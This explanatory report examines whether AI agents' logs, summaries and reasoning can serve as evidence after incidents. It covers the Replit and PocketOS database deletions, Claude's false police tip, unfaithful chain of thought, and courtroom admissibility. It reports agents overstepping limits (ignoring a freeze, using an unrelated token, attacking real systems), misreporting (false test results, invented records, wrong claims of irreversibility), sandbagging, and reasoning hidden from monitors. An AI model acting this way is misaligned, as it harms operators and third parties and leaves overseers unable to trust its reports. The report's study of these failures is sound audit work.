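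One harness, SWE-agent, regularly lost information without any interference. With GPT-5.5, its records lacked at least one tool call in 19 of 28 runs, and 37 of the model's 412 calls (9%) were missing overall. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply. When the model sent several, SWE-agent rejected them all, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This accounts for 21 of the missing calls. Another 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and the remaining two are unexplained.

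SWE-agent refused nearly all of these calls, so they probably changed nothing and the records concealed no damage. Refused calls can still matter. In Nian and colleagues' example of a blocked email, the auditor needed to know about the first attempt to judge the second. The cause is also hard to classify, because the software did what its programmers wrote, but a reader of the record has no sign that anything is missing.

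Across all three sets of runs, Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records (9%) would mislead a reader. Of those 33, 31 came from SWE-agent, making up 37% of its 84 records, while the other four harnesses together had a rate below 1%. SWE-agent's rate also varied by model. The checks found misleading records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5, and they missed another four GPT-5.5 records that lacked a call. An operator who switches models may therefore get a less complete log from the same harness.

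The researchers also made one harness, aider, write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it omitted the model's first reply from the record. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain they had added to aider verified on all 28 false records.

### Can a careful reader tell?

Dai and colleagues tested whether an examiner with only the harness's record could tell if someone had altered it. They used 115 pairs of records, and in one copy of each pair they removed a message, changed one, or added one for something that never happened. They refined the changes until a model that saw both copies side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, little better than guessing. Each reader then saw a single copy and judged whether it had been altered.

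| Reader | Named the fault the agent had worked on | Called an altered record altered | Called an unaltered record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority verdict) | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The first column shows why logs are useful to engineers, who mostly want to know what went wrong. The other two columns matter in a dispute. Gemini caught the most alterations, but only because it flagged so many records. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 records are altered. Claude would flag about five of them along with 52 honest ones, and Gemini would flag about nine along with 413 honest ones. Most of the records flagged by either model would be honest, so a flag would not justify an accusation.

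Omissions were especially hard to spot. Claude noticed 39% of the removed messages and 66% of the invented ones. In a separate test, Claude was asked directly whether each of aider's records was faithful. It flagged all 14 records with the invented paragraph. It also flagged seven of the 14 with the missing reply and five of 13 honest ones, so it could not really tell those two groups apart. A stronger model may catch more inventions, but the text contains no sign of a clean omission.

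The models also overestimated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and label whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported each one. In one record, a tool's output confirmed that a test file had not changed, which counts as support. The agent then said that all checks had passed, which does not. Claude labeled 87% of its quotations as supported, but only 69% were. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%. An examiner who has a model read the logs should therefore not rely on the model's own account of how well its conclusions are supported.

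The study used carefully made alterations, so readers would probably catch crude ones more often. The participants were volunteers who knew the researchers. Professional investigators might do better, but they would also have to work through real records far longer than those of a seven-minute task.

### How well a second record works

Comparing the logs with an outside record worked much better than reading them. Dai and colleagues used one check to look for messages that the harness had left out, and a "reverse check" to look for invented or changed entries, which have no counterpart in the outside record.

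| Set of records | Omissions found | Changes found | Inventions found | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 of 115 after more exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 0 of 56 |

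The middle row is the strongest evidence, with 64 of 66 alterations found and no false alarms from the reverse check. The researchers set every rule before those records existed, so they could not have fitted the rules to the results. The omission check also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these were the SWE-agent records with missing calls. For one of the two harnesses in the last row, the researchers' original script for reading the records failed, and they had to correct it.

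The first row is a warning for anyone copying the method. A harness legitimately writes some text that never reaches the model, such as the output of the last tool in a run. Before it had exemptions for such cases, the reverse check wrongly flagged about a third of the honest records. A company with its own record format should expect a similar period of false alarms. Even a result of 0 in 84 is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. At that upper limit, a company with 10,000 runs a day would get about 350 false alarms daily.

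The one missed change turned "FAILED" into "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The model never received that output, so the record of model traffic had no copy to compare it with. In another test, a model was given the rules and asked to add an invented passage to each of 100 records without detection. All 65 attempts that used new wording failed, but the 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record went undetected. A one-line fix stopped this, but the stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness.

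Outside records can have gaps too. The model provider returned a copy of every call in the main GPT-5.5 test. For the two harnesses the researchers added later, it returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other.

A simpler alternative is a checklist of the tools that must appear in every record. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a study of financial agents, tested this by deleting tool calls from the records of 48 runs. The checklist caught the deletions in the 24 runs where the deleted calls were compulsory, but missed them in the 24 where the calls were optional. Comparison with a second record, written as each tool finished, revealed the deletions in all 48. But the same process wrote both records, so the study doesn't show what would happen if that process failed or its owner lied.

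All these tests altered records in known ways and had an honest operator who ran the outside recorder.

### Estimating what every record missed

Comparing two records reveals events that are missing from one of them, but not events that are missing from both. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, so they catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applies this method, called capture-recapture, to agents' actions.

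The two "catches" are telemetry, meaning the logs that software sends out as it runs, and the end state, meaning what the database and outgoing mail contain afterwards. Suppose an examiner finds:

- 40 actions in telemetry only
- 10 actions in the end state only
- 50 actions in both

The examiner has seen 100 actions. The end state contains 60 of them, and telemetry recorded 50 of those 60, or five-sixths. If telemetry also recorded five-sixths of everything else, its 90 actions imply a total of 90 ÷ (5/6) = 108. The same answer comes from estimating the unseen actions directly:

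unseen = (telemetry only × end state only) / both = (40 × 10) / 50 = 8

The ten actions found only in the end state are enough to prove that telemetry is incomplete. The formula gives an estimate of about eight more that left no trace in either source, but the examiner cannot use it to determine what they were or whether any broke a rule.

Theodoro tested the method on a laptop by replaying recorded sessions of agents that handled office tickets. Each run took about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions, and a separate ledger kept the true count. In the main test, the components that delivered the telemetry crashed partway through and restarted 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8% of the actions were then missing from every source.

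The method produced an estimate of the number of actions and a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true number about 95% of the time. The interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs analyzed. The estimate was typically off by about four actions, while the agent's own log typically missed 62 and a count of every action that appeared in any source typically missed 22.

Theodoro had planned 300 runs and excluded 23 for technical reasons. Most were excluded because the laptop went to sleep or ran low on battery, and none of the failures seemed to result from the lost telemetry. If the excluded runs count as failures, the method succeeded in 269 of 300, just under the 90% minimum Theodoro had set in advance, though the margin of error extends to both sides of that minimum. Theodoro also scored the 20 excluded runs that had left full records, and the interval was right in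 19. The success rate of 269 in 277 therefore seems a fair description of this test, although the runs shared sessions and were not fully independent.

When Theodoro removed the end state and used two telemetry logs alone, the interval was right in only 10 of 277 runs. The same crash had hit both logs, so they lost many of the same actions. The remaining records therefore matched closely, and under the formula, a close match implies that little is missing.

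Gaps and errors in the records are the method's main weakness, because they can make its results badly wrong without any sign in the output. Theodoro sets out six conditions for relying on the method. Most of the percentages below come from four earlier studies in which a program deleted log entries at random.

| Condition | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| No trusted counter numbers every action | If there is one, the examiner can simply read the total |
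| Entries for the same action can be matched exactly | The interval was right 40% of the time in one setting, against 95% with exact matching |
| At least two logs list every action separately, and do not lose whole batches at once | 76% when the agent ran scripts that no log broke down into actions, and 47% when logs lost a script's entries together |
| One source is of a different kind from the others | 4% with two telemetry logs alone |
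| Actions that all the logs lose are as visible in the end state as other actions | 19% when logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end state could not show |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56% when logs lost twelve actions in a row |

The fifth condition is the hardest to check. Suppose that telemetry missed 40 actions in the example, and later changes had overwritten 30 of them, so the end state showed only 10 of the 40. The examiner would still count 40, 10 and 50, and would still estimate a total of 108 instead of the true 130. The formula's result would not reveal this error, so an examiner has to study how the company's logs work before using the formula.

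Dishonesty is a further problem. Theodoro's live test had no adversary, although agents have altered their own traces in other researchers' tests. An operator who wanted to hide refunds would presumably remove them from every source it controlled. Whether a record was missing would then depend on the action it recorded, which defeats capture-recapture. The method is better suited to an honest company that wants to know how many records it has lost in crashes.

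### Why an agent's summary is not a log

Most people who use agents read the agent's own summary of what it did, not a log or an estimate. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,115 real programming sessions. On average, a summary mentioned about 9% of the actions in the log.

Much of the 91% omission rate comes from the length of the sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The study matched each claim to at most one action, so at least 93% of the actions in such a session would count as omitted, even if all four claims were precise and true. A sentence like "I updated all the tests" would count as one action even if it described twenty. A useful summary would not list every file the agent opened, so the 91% does not measure dishonesty.

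When a model read only the agent's report and tried to list the types of action in the log, it scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match, so an examiner could reconstruct little from such a summary. Reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not a developer later had to change the agent's work, so an incomplete report was not a sign that the work would need changes. When agents departed from their original plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work they had done.

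Some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only text searches and no test run. Another reported creating a request to merge its code, but the log showed only that it had looked at existing results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such claims are. A model judged 35% of claims unsupported, but the researchers draw no conclusion from that figure because the model agreed with a human reader on only 56% of a sample of 99 claims and was usually the more lenient of the two.

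The comparison also treats the harness's log as complete. If a log had lost the entry for a test run, a true report of that run would look false. All the sessions involved programming, and 83% came from one product, Claude Code.

A harness adds log entries automatically, whereas the model writes the summary afterwards and selects what to include. An examiner can still use the summary as a list of claims to test.

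### From test results to a company's own log

These studies use quite different methods, and together they give strong reason not to assume that a log is complete because its entries look orderly. Korman, the Datadog researchers, and Dai and colleagues all found gaps by comparing a log with actions they already knew about. Dai and colleagues also provide good evidence that reading a log closely is a poor substitute for this comparison.

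The studies do not support a general figure for how much agent logs leave out. The measured rates come from short programming tasks run by one research group and from replayed sessions on one laptop. The Microsoft cases involve a single vendor and include no rates. Even within *Hearsay*, the share of misleading records ranged from below 1% to 37% depending on the harness. None of the studies includes a case of a company falsifying its log to win a dispute, so a seller cannot use them to estimate how likely that is.

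The retailer would learn more from testing its own system. If the harness were losing 1% of entries at random and staff made 300 small refunds through the agent, the chance that all 300 would appear in the log would be only about 5%. But losses often come in blocks, so the retailer should spread the refunds over several weeks and restart some components during that time. It should also repeat the test after each change of model or software.

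A test like this can find accidental loss, but a dishonest retailer could make sure the test refunds were logged. The sellers can guard against that by placing some of the orders themselves, asking the agent for refunds as ordinary customers would, and requesting the log entries only later.

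## Reconstructing what happened after an incident

So far, the main question about the retailer's €900 refund has been whether a manager approved it. To explain the refund, an investigator must answer four questions that require different evidence.

| Question | What a good log supplies | What else the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The tool call, with its arguments and result | The payment company's record, and the state of the accounts afterwards |
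| In what order? | Times, and identifiers that link one step to the next | Other systems' times, and a check on how far the clocks disagree |
| What caused it? | The messages and tool results that came before the call | Everything the model saw, its version and settings, the harness's configuration, and reruns with one thing changed |
| Who had authorized it? | The grant or approval, and the account behind it | The policy and permissions in force that day, and the people who gave the instructions |

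Logs are best at answering the first two questions. If the agent read a customer's message at 14:09 and made the refund at 14:10, the order is clear, but the agent might have made the refund without reading the message. A trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, as Nian and colleagues point out, so investigators have to infer the connections.

Even listing what the model saw can be hard. Kirgis and colleagues note that in an evaluation, the benchmark, the harness and the model provider each supply part of the model's instructions. Similarly, the retailer writes some of its agent's instructions, the vendor adds others, and the payment company describes its own refund tool.

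A valid payment key shows that the payment company's system would accept the refund, but not that anyone at the retailer wanted the agent to make it. These two parts of the question about authority are easy to confuse.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a company that hosts software and tools for writing it. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing more without permission, but it then ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin posted screenshots of his conversation with the agent on X, where Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied.

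The session and the empty database showed what the agent had done, and Masad confirmed it. The conversation also showed that Lemkin had told the agent to stop before it ran the command. The evidence conflicted on whether the agent was authorized to make changes. Lemkin had forbidden them, but the agent's access allowed them because nothing separated the development database from the live one. Masad announced that Replit would start separating the two automatically.

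The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. He had already complained that the agent invented user records and reported false test results, so he had reason to be suspicious.

The agent also offered a cause, writing that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. The empty results may well have come before the command, and a log could confirm that, but neither man's posts establish that they caused it. "Panicked" describes a human state, and the model may have produced the word because it suits an apology.

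### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, the Cursor editor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The request specified one operation, "volumeDelete", and one storage volume.

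Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He printed the same command and confirmed that Railway's system had carried it out. Crane blamed Railway for much of the damage, so their agreement about the command is good evidence of what the agent did.

They disagreed at first about the damage. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane restored the service from a copy that was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. Railway did keep separate backups offsite, but Abdelwahab said the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The state of a system after an incident is strong evidence, but the customer's view of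 that state was wrong for three days.

The exact command also affected what Railway could recover. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, another customer asked for the same recovery after a command inside the database had erased its tables. A reply explained that the cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot in case that happens. An investigator could not tell the two cases apart from a log entry that read "database deleted".

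Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete a volume. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had access to the whole account, but conceded that the process for creating tokens had not made the choice obvious. Railway's record of the token should show which type it was, but not who used it. Railway's system treated the request like one from a person's command line or an automatic script, so its log probably could not show that an agent had sent it.

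Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, and published the reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Several details are doubtful:

- It called the deletion irreversible, and Railway reversed it.
- The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The deletion was a request to a hosting company.
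- It did not mention the token, at least in the text that Crane published, although the deletion depended on it.

Crane treats the confession as "the agent on the record". It is better evidence of the rules in the agent's instructions, which Crane could compare with the project's files, than of why the agent acted. Neither account includes the full session, so outsiders do not know whether anything the agent had read suggested that the volume belonged to staging. They also do not know why Cursor's own protections did not stop the request, though Cursor's logs might show this.

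### The false police tip, July 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of unintended actions. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their own web tool.

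Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report at length. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote in the Philadelphia police's tip form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

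Two independent records establish what happened when an AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia Police. Anthropic's transcript has the text of the tip, and the police had the submission, dated 18 July at 11:27 p.m. According to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), a spam filter removed the tip before it reached detectives. The police record shows this outcome, which Anthropic could not have seen.

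The tip was itself an account by the agent, and it was false in two ways. The agent was a language model and had not been in the street, and the page contained no description of a suspect for anyone to match. An investigator could miss the second falsehood without a copy of the page as the model saw it.

Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic still lists the false murder tip as a form Claude should not have submitted. An examiner checking the run against the written instructions would have had to decide whether the tip counted as "destructive".

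The cause is the least certain part. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but says its view of these cases may change with further analysis. That reading fits both the empty contact fields and the task, which asked for examples but sent the model to real pages.

Anthropic had the transcript from the start but did not find the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. In the meantime, following the earlier break-ins at other organisations' systems, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, described monitors that looked for models escaping from their test environments in evaluations of unreleased models. Neither the scan nor the monitors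 were designed to find a false statement on a public form by a model that had been on sale since 2025. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Sources differ even on when Anthropic told the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives 7 October, while a note on Anthropic's report gives 8 October. Both may be right, since the two sides reportedly met the day after the first contact. An investigator often has to work out whether two dates conflict or refer to different events.

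Outsiders know much less about the other cases. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These omissions are reasonable, but they prevent readers from comparing Anthropic's account with the servers' records. The shortened links are a smaller problem for log designers, because a harness that records only the address the agent requested will log the link-shortening service and not the page behind it.

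### Why a rerun may turn out differently

If an investigator reruns the task to find the cause of an incident and the agent behaves properly, the result proves little.

Rerunning an AI system from the same starting point may not reproduce the incident, and one reason is sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software running it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different token early in a run can lead to a different tool call and result, which can change the rest of the run.

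In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. If every run carries the same risk, that is about 21% per run. A single rerun would then look harmless 79% of the time:

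1 − 9/43 ≈ 0.79

If the behaviour occurs in 21% of runs, an investigator would need 13 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.79¹³ is just under 0.05. If it occurs in 1% of runs, the investigator would need about 300.

Operators can set the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token, but the output can still vary. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the size of the group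 no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. Whoever runs the model's servers can make this fix, but for most agents that is the provider, not the operator.

The model may also have changed since the incident. Providers update and retire models, and the operator of a hosted model cannot keep a copy.

Outside systems change too, often because of the incident. Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway began delaying deletions requested by software for 48 hours, as it already did for those made on its dashboard. The agent's command would now leave the database recoverable. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding the police tip, so its staff cannot repeat that run under the original conditions.

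### What to save for a faithful replay

Playing back the saved steps of a run requires no model and gives the same result every time, but it shows only what happened. To study causes, an investigator has to restart the model from a chosen step. For that, the operator must have saved:

1. The complete input to the model at every step, including hidden instructions, tool descriptions, and any earlier text that the harness shortened or dropped.
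2. The exact version of the model and its settings, including the temperature and any random seed, a number that fixes the random choices.
3. Every reply from the model, including tool calls that the harness refused.
4. Every tool result as it arrived, including errors and copies of webpages.
5. A snapshot of the files and data the agent could change, from before the run.
6. The version and configuration of the harness, and the permissions in force.
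7. The times of events, and the order in which parallel steps finished.

During the replay, the harness returns the saved result for each tool call, so the replay doesn't issue a second €900 refund. This works as long as the model repeats its original calls. If it looks up a different customer this time, the harness has no saved result to return, and the investigator has to use a simulated database or stop there.

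A replay is most useful when investigators deliberately change one thing. Suppose the retailer suspects that a sentence in the customer's message led to the refund. Staff restart the agent 50 times from the moment before it read the message, and another 50 times from the same point with the sentence removed. If the agent issues the refund in 30 of the first group and 2 of the second, the sentence was probably a cause. If the counts are similar, the investigators should look for another cause.

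Anthropic used this method on one of the break-ins. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They may have attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. To test this, researchers edited a saved transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and let the model continue. It still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This weakens the explanation without ruling it out, since the edits may not have removed the effect of the original instructions. Anthropic published the transcript, so other researchers can try their own edits.

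### Finding the step that went wrong

A long run may contain hundreds of steps, and the harmful one often results from an earlier mistake. Suppose the retailer's agent opens the wrong customer's file at step 3, reads that customer's complaint at step 6 and makes the refund at step 9. A reader will notice the refund, but the mistake to correct is opening the wrong file at step 3.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure how well language models identify the agent and step that caused a failure. It used failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than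 guessing.

Those figures come from old models, and better methods have since appeared. *AgentRx* (Barke and colleagues, 2026) presents 115 failed runs, each with its critical step marked by hand. A program derives rules from the tools' formats and the agent's policy, checks every step against those rules and lists the violations with the evidence for each. A language model given this list finds the critical step more often than models using earlier methods. Missing fields in the log limit this method too.

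The readers in *Hearsay* had an easier task because they had to name the software fault the agent was working on, not the step where the agent went wrong.

People also have trouble identifying decisive steps, because the definition depends on what would have happened if the step had been correct. To be sure that step 3 was decisive, someone has to correct it and see whether the run then succeeds. An investigator can therefore treat a model's answer as a suggestion and test it with a replay.

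### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some logs keep it. This reasoning seems to show directly why a model acted. Kirgis and colleagues consider it especially important because signs of intent often appear there before they appear in any action. In one case they cite, OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities. It then answered honestly, so its answers alone would not have revealed this.

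A model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its behaviour. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured answer C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the written reasoning should have included it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. The explanations that left it out were longer on average, so detail is a poor sign of accuracy.

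Similar concerns apply to the models in two of the incidents. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report that Anthropic published with the model, says that the model often wrote during tests that it suspected it was being tested. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic expected that the model "maintained high unverbalized awareness" in the tests where it did not write this. Even if the transcript of the police tip contains no such suspicion, an investigator therefore cannot conclude that the model treated the page as real. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, made some decisions outside its visible reasoning, according to Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage* (2026).

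A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a model struggles to hide a harmful plan that it has to work out in writing. This may apply to a complicated break-in, but deleting a volume or filling in a form takes one call and needs hardly any planning.

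An investigator therefore has good reason to examine the payments if the refund agent wrote "the limit is €100, so I will split this into nine payments", but innocent-looking reasoning does little to clear the agent. The investigator should also check whether the log contains the original reasoning, because some providers return only a summary.

An explanation that the agent writes afterwards is weaker evidence still. The model produces it from the conversation so far, often in reply to an accusatory question, and has no stored record of its earlier computation. Both of the agents that deleted databases wrongly described the loss as permanent. Anyone in Lemkin's or Crane's position should ask the hosting company about backups before relying on the agent's account.

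### Identifying the author when logs are missing

Sometimes the only evidence left is the text that agents produced. This can happen when staff copy an agent's output into an email or support ticket and lose the record of who wrote what, or when several companies each hold part of the log and one refuses to share its part. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing for identifying the author in such cases.

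Each agent has a secret key. As its model generates text, the key slightly changes the probabilities of the next token, which leaves a pattern too faint for a reader to notice. Later, an auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and looks for the points where the best-matching key changes. Those points divide the text into sections, each attributed to the agent whose key matches best.

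In tests with four to six agents, the method credited 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it identified the right agent 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, while other methods scored 0% to 4.2%. The two tests use different measures, so their results can only be compared roughly, but the lower figures are far too low to support an accusation. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, although the other methods' scores suggest that the test was harder than picking one agent.

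The method has to be in place before the incident, because nobody can add the pattern to finished text. It also identifies only who wrote a passage, not what anyone did. In the refund case, it might show that the support agent wrote "refund approved", rather than the agent that delegated the task to it, but it would not show whether anyone had approved the refund.

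## What courts and legal findings require beyond a log

Suppose the seller sues over the €900 refund, and the retailer offers its log as proof that a manager approved it. The judge first decides whether the log is admissible, meaning that the court may use it as evidence. The judge or jury that decides the facts then decides how much weight the log deserves. Even if everyone believes every entry, the log may not prove the legal fact in dispute, which is whether a manager approved the refund in the sense the contract requires.

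People often treat these questions as one. A vendor that advertises "court-admissible" logs promises only that a court will consider them, which is usually the easiest requirement to meet.

### Getting a log admitted in the United States

In a US federal court, the retailer would have to authenticate the log and deal with the rule against hearsay.

| Federal Rule of Evidence | What the retailer must show | What stays open |
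|---|---|---|
| 901 | Enough evidence for a jury to find that the file is the harness's log | Whether the entries are true |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's certificate that the system produces accurate results | Whether it did so this time |
| 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a copy matches the original, usually because their hashes match | Whether the original was true or complete |
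| 803(6), for business records | Someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the event, and the business routinely makes and keeps such records | Whether the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy, which the other side may try to show |

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, calls the Rule 901 standard low. The two kinds of certificate available since 2017 make the standard even easier to meet, because an engineer no longer has to come to court just to identify a file.

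If an expert copies the retailer's log and truthfully certifies that the copy and the original have the same hash, the court knows that it has the same file the expert copied. As with a hash chain, the match does not show whether an approval in the file is false. According to a note quoted by the Advisory Committee, a certificate about the system also "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

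The rules blur this line, because one way to authenticate a machine's output under Rule 901 is to show that the process "produces an accurate result", which sounds like a test of reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines what would happen if the rule-makers deleted that provision. A memo to the committee warned that deleting it could make simple machine records harder to authenticate, and many log entries are such records.

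Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers to prove what it asserts. US courts have generally held that data a machine produces by itself is not hearsay, because the rule concerns statements by people. An agent's log mixes several kinds of content:

- The harness's automatic entry for the time and amount of the refund is probably not hearsay.
- A manager's typed note, "approved, regular customer", is a person's statement, so the retailer would probably rely on the business-records exception.
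- The model's own sentence, "the manager has approved this", fits neither category well. No person made the statement, but it is also nothing like a reading from a thermometer.

If the seller uses the retailer's log against the retailer, the court will normally treat the entries as the retailer's own statements, which the hearsay rule does not exclude. When and why a record was written also matter. In 1943 the US Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a routine business record because the report's main use was in litigation. A summary that the retailer asks its agent to write after the seller complains could meet the same objection.

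Courts in other countries make similar distinctions. Polity's *The witness you may not need* (2026) describes a South African case in which prosecutors relied on mobile phone records without calling a witness from the network. The High Court confirmed that such records may count as real evidence rather than hearsay, depending on how they were created.

### Proposed US rules for AI evidence

Existing US evidence rules require an expert who relies on an AI tool to show that the tool is reliable (Rule 702). But a party that offers the tool's output without an expert usually has to show only that the output is relevant and authentic, according to the National Law Review.

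Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying the tests for expert testimony to the output itself. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After the public comment period, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule yet. Most commenters had found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

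The committee's revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side. A court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances.

The committee planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest possible start more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

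Even if the rule takes effect, it probably won't cover most of an agent's log. The rule applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. "Refund of €900 sent at 14:10" is an ordinary statement of fact. A model's conclusion that "all March refunds complied with company policy" is much closer to an expert opinion. Law professor Andrea Roth has suggested limiting the rule to "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

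For evidence the rule does cover, the draft note tells judges to consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. An operator who saved everything needed for a replay would be better able to answer these questions.

What agents say about themselves poses a separate problem. In an article abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no US rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from testifying that a chatbot identified the culprit. By the same reasoning, Crane could perhaps have told a court that the agent "confessed" to guessing before it deleted the PocketOS database.

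Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts would exclude them unless an exception applied. The Advisory Committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's approach still seems sensible for an AI agent's explanation of its own conduct, which is much more like a second-hand account than a measurement.

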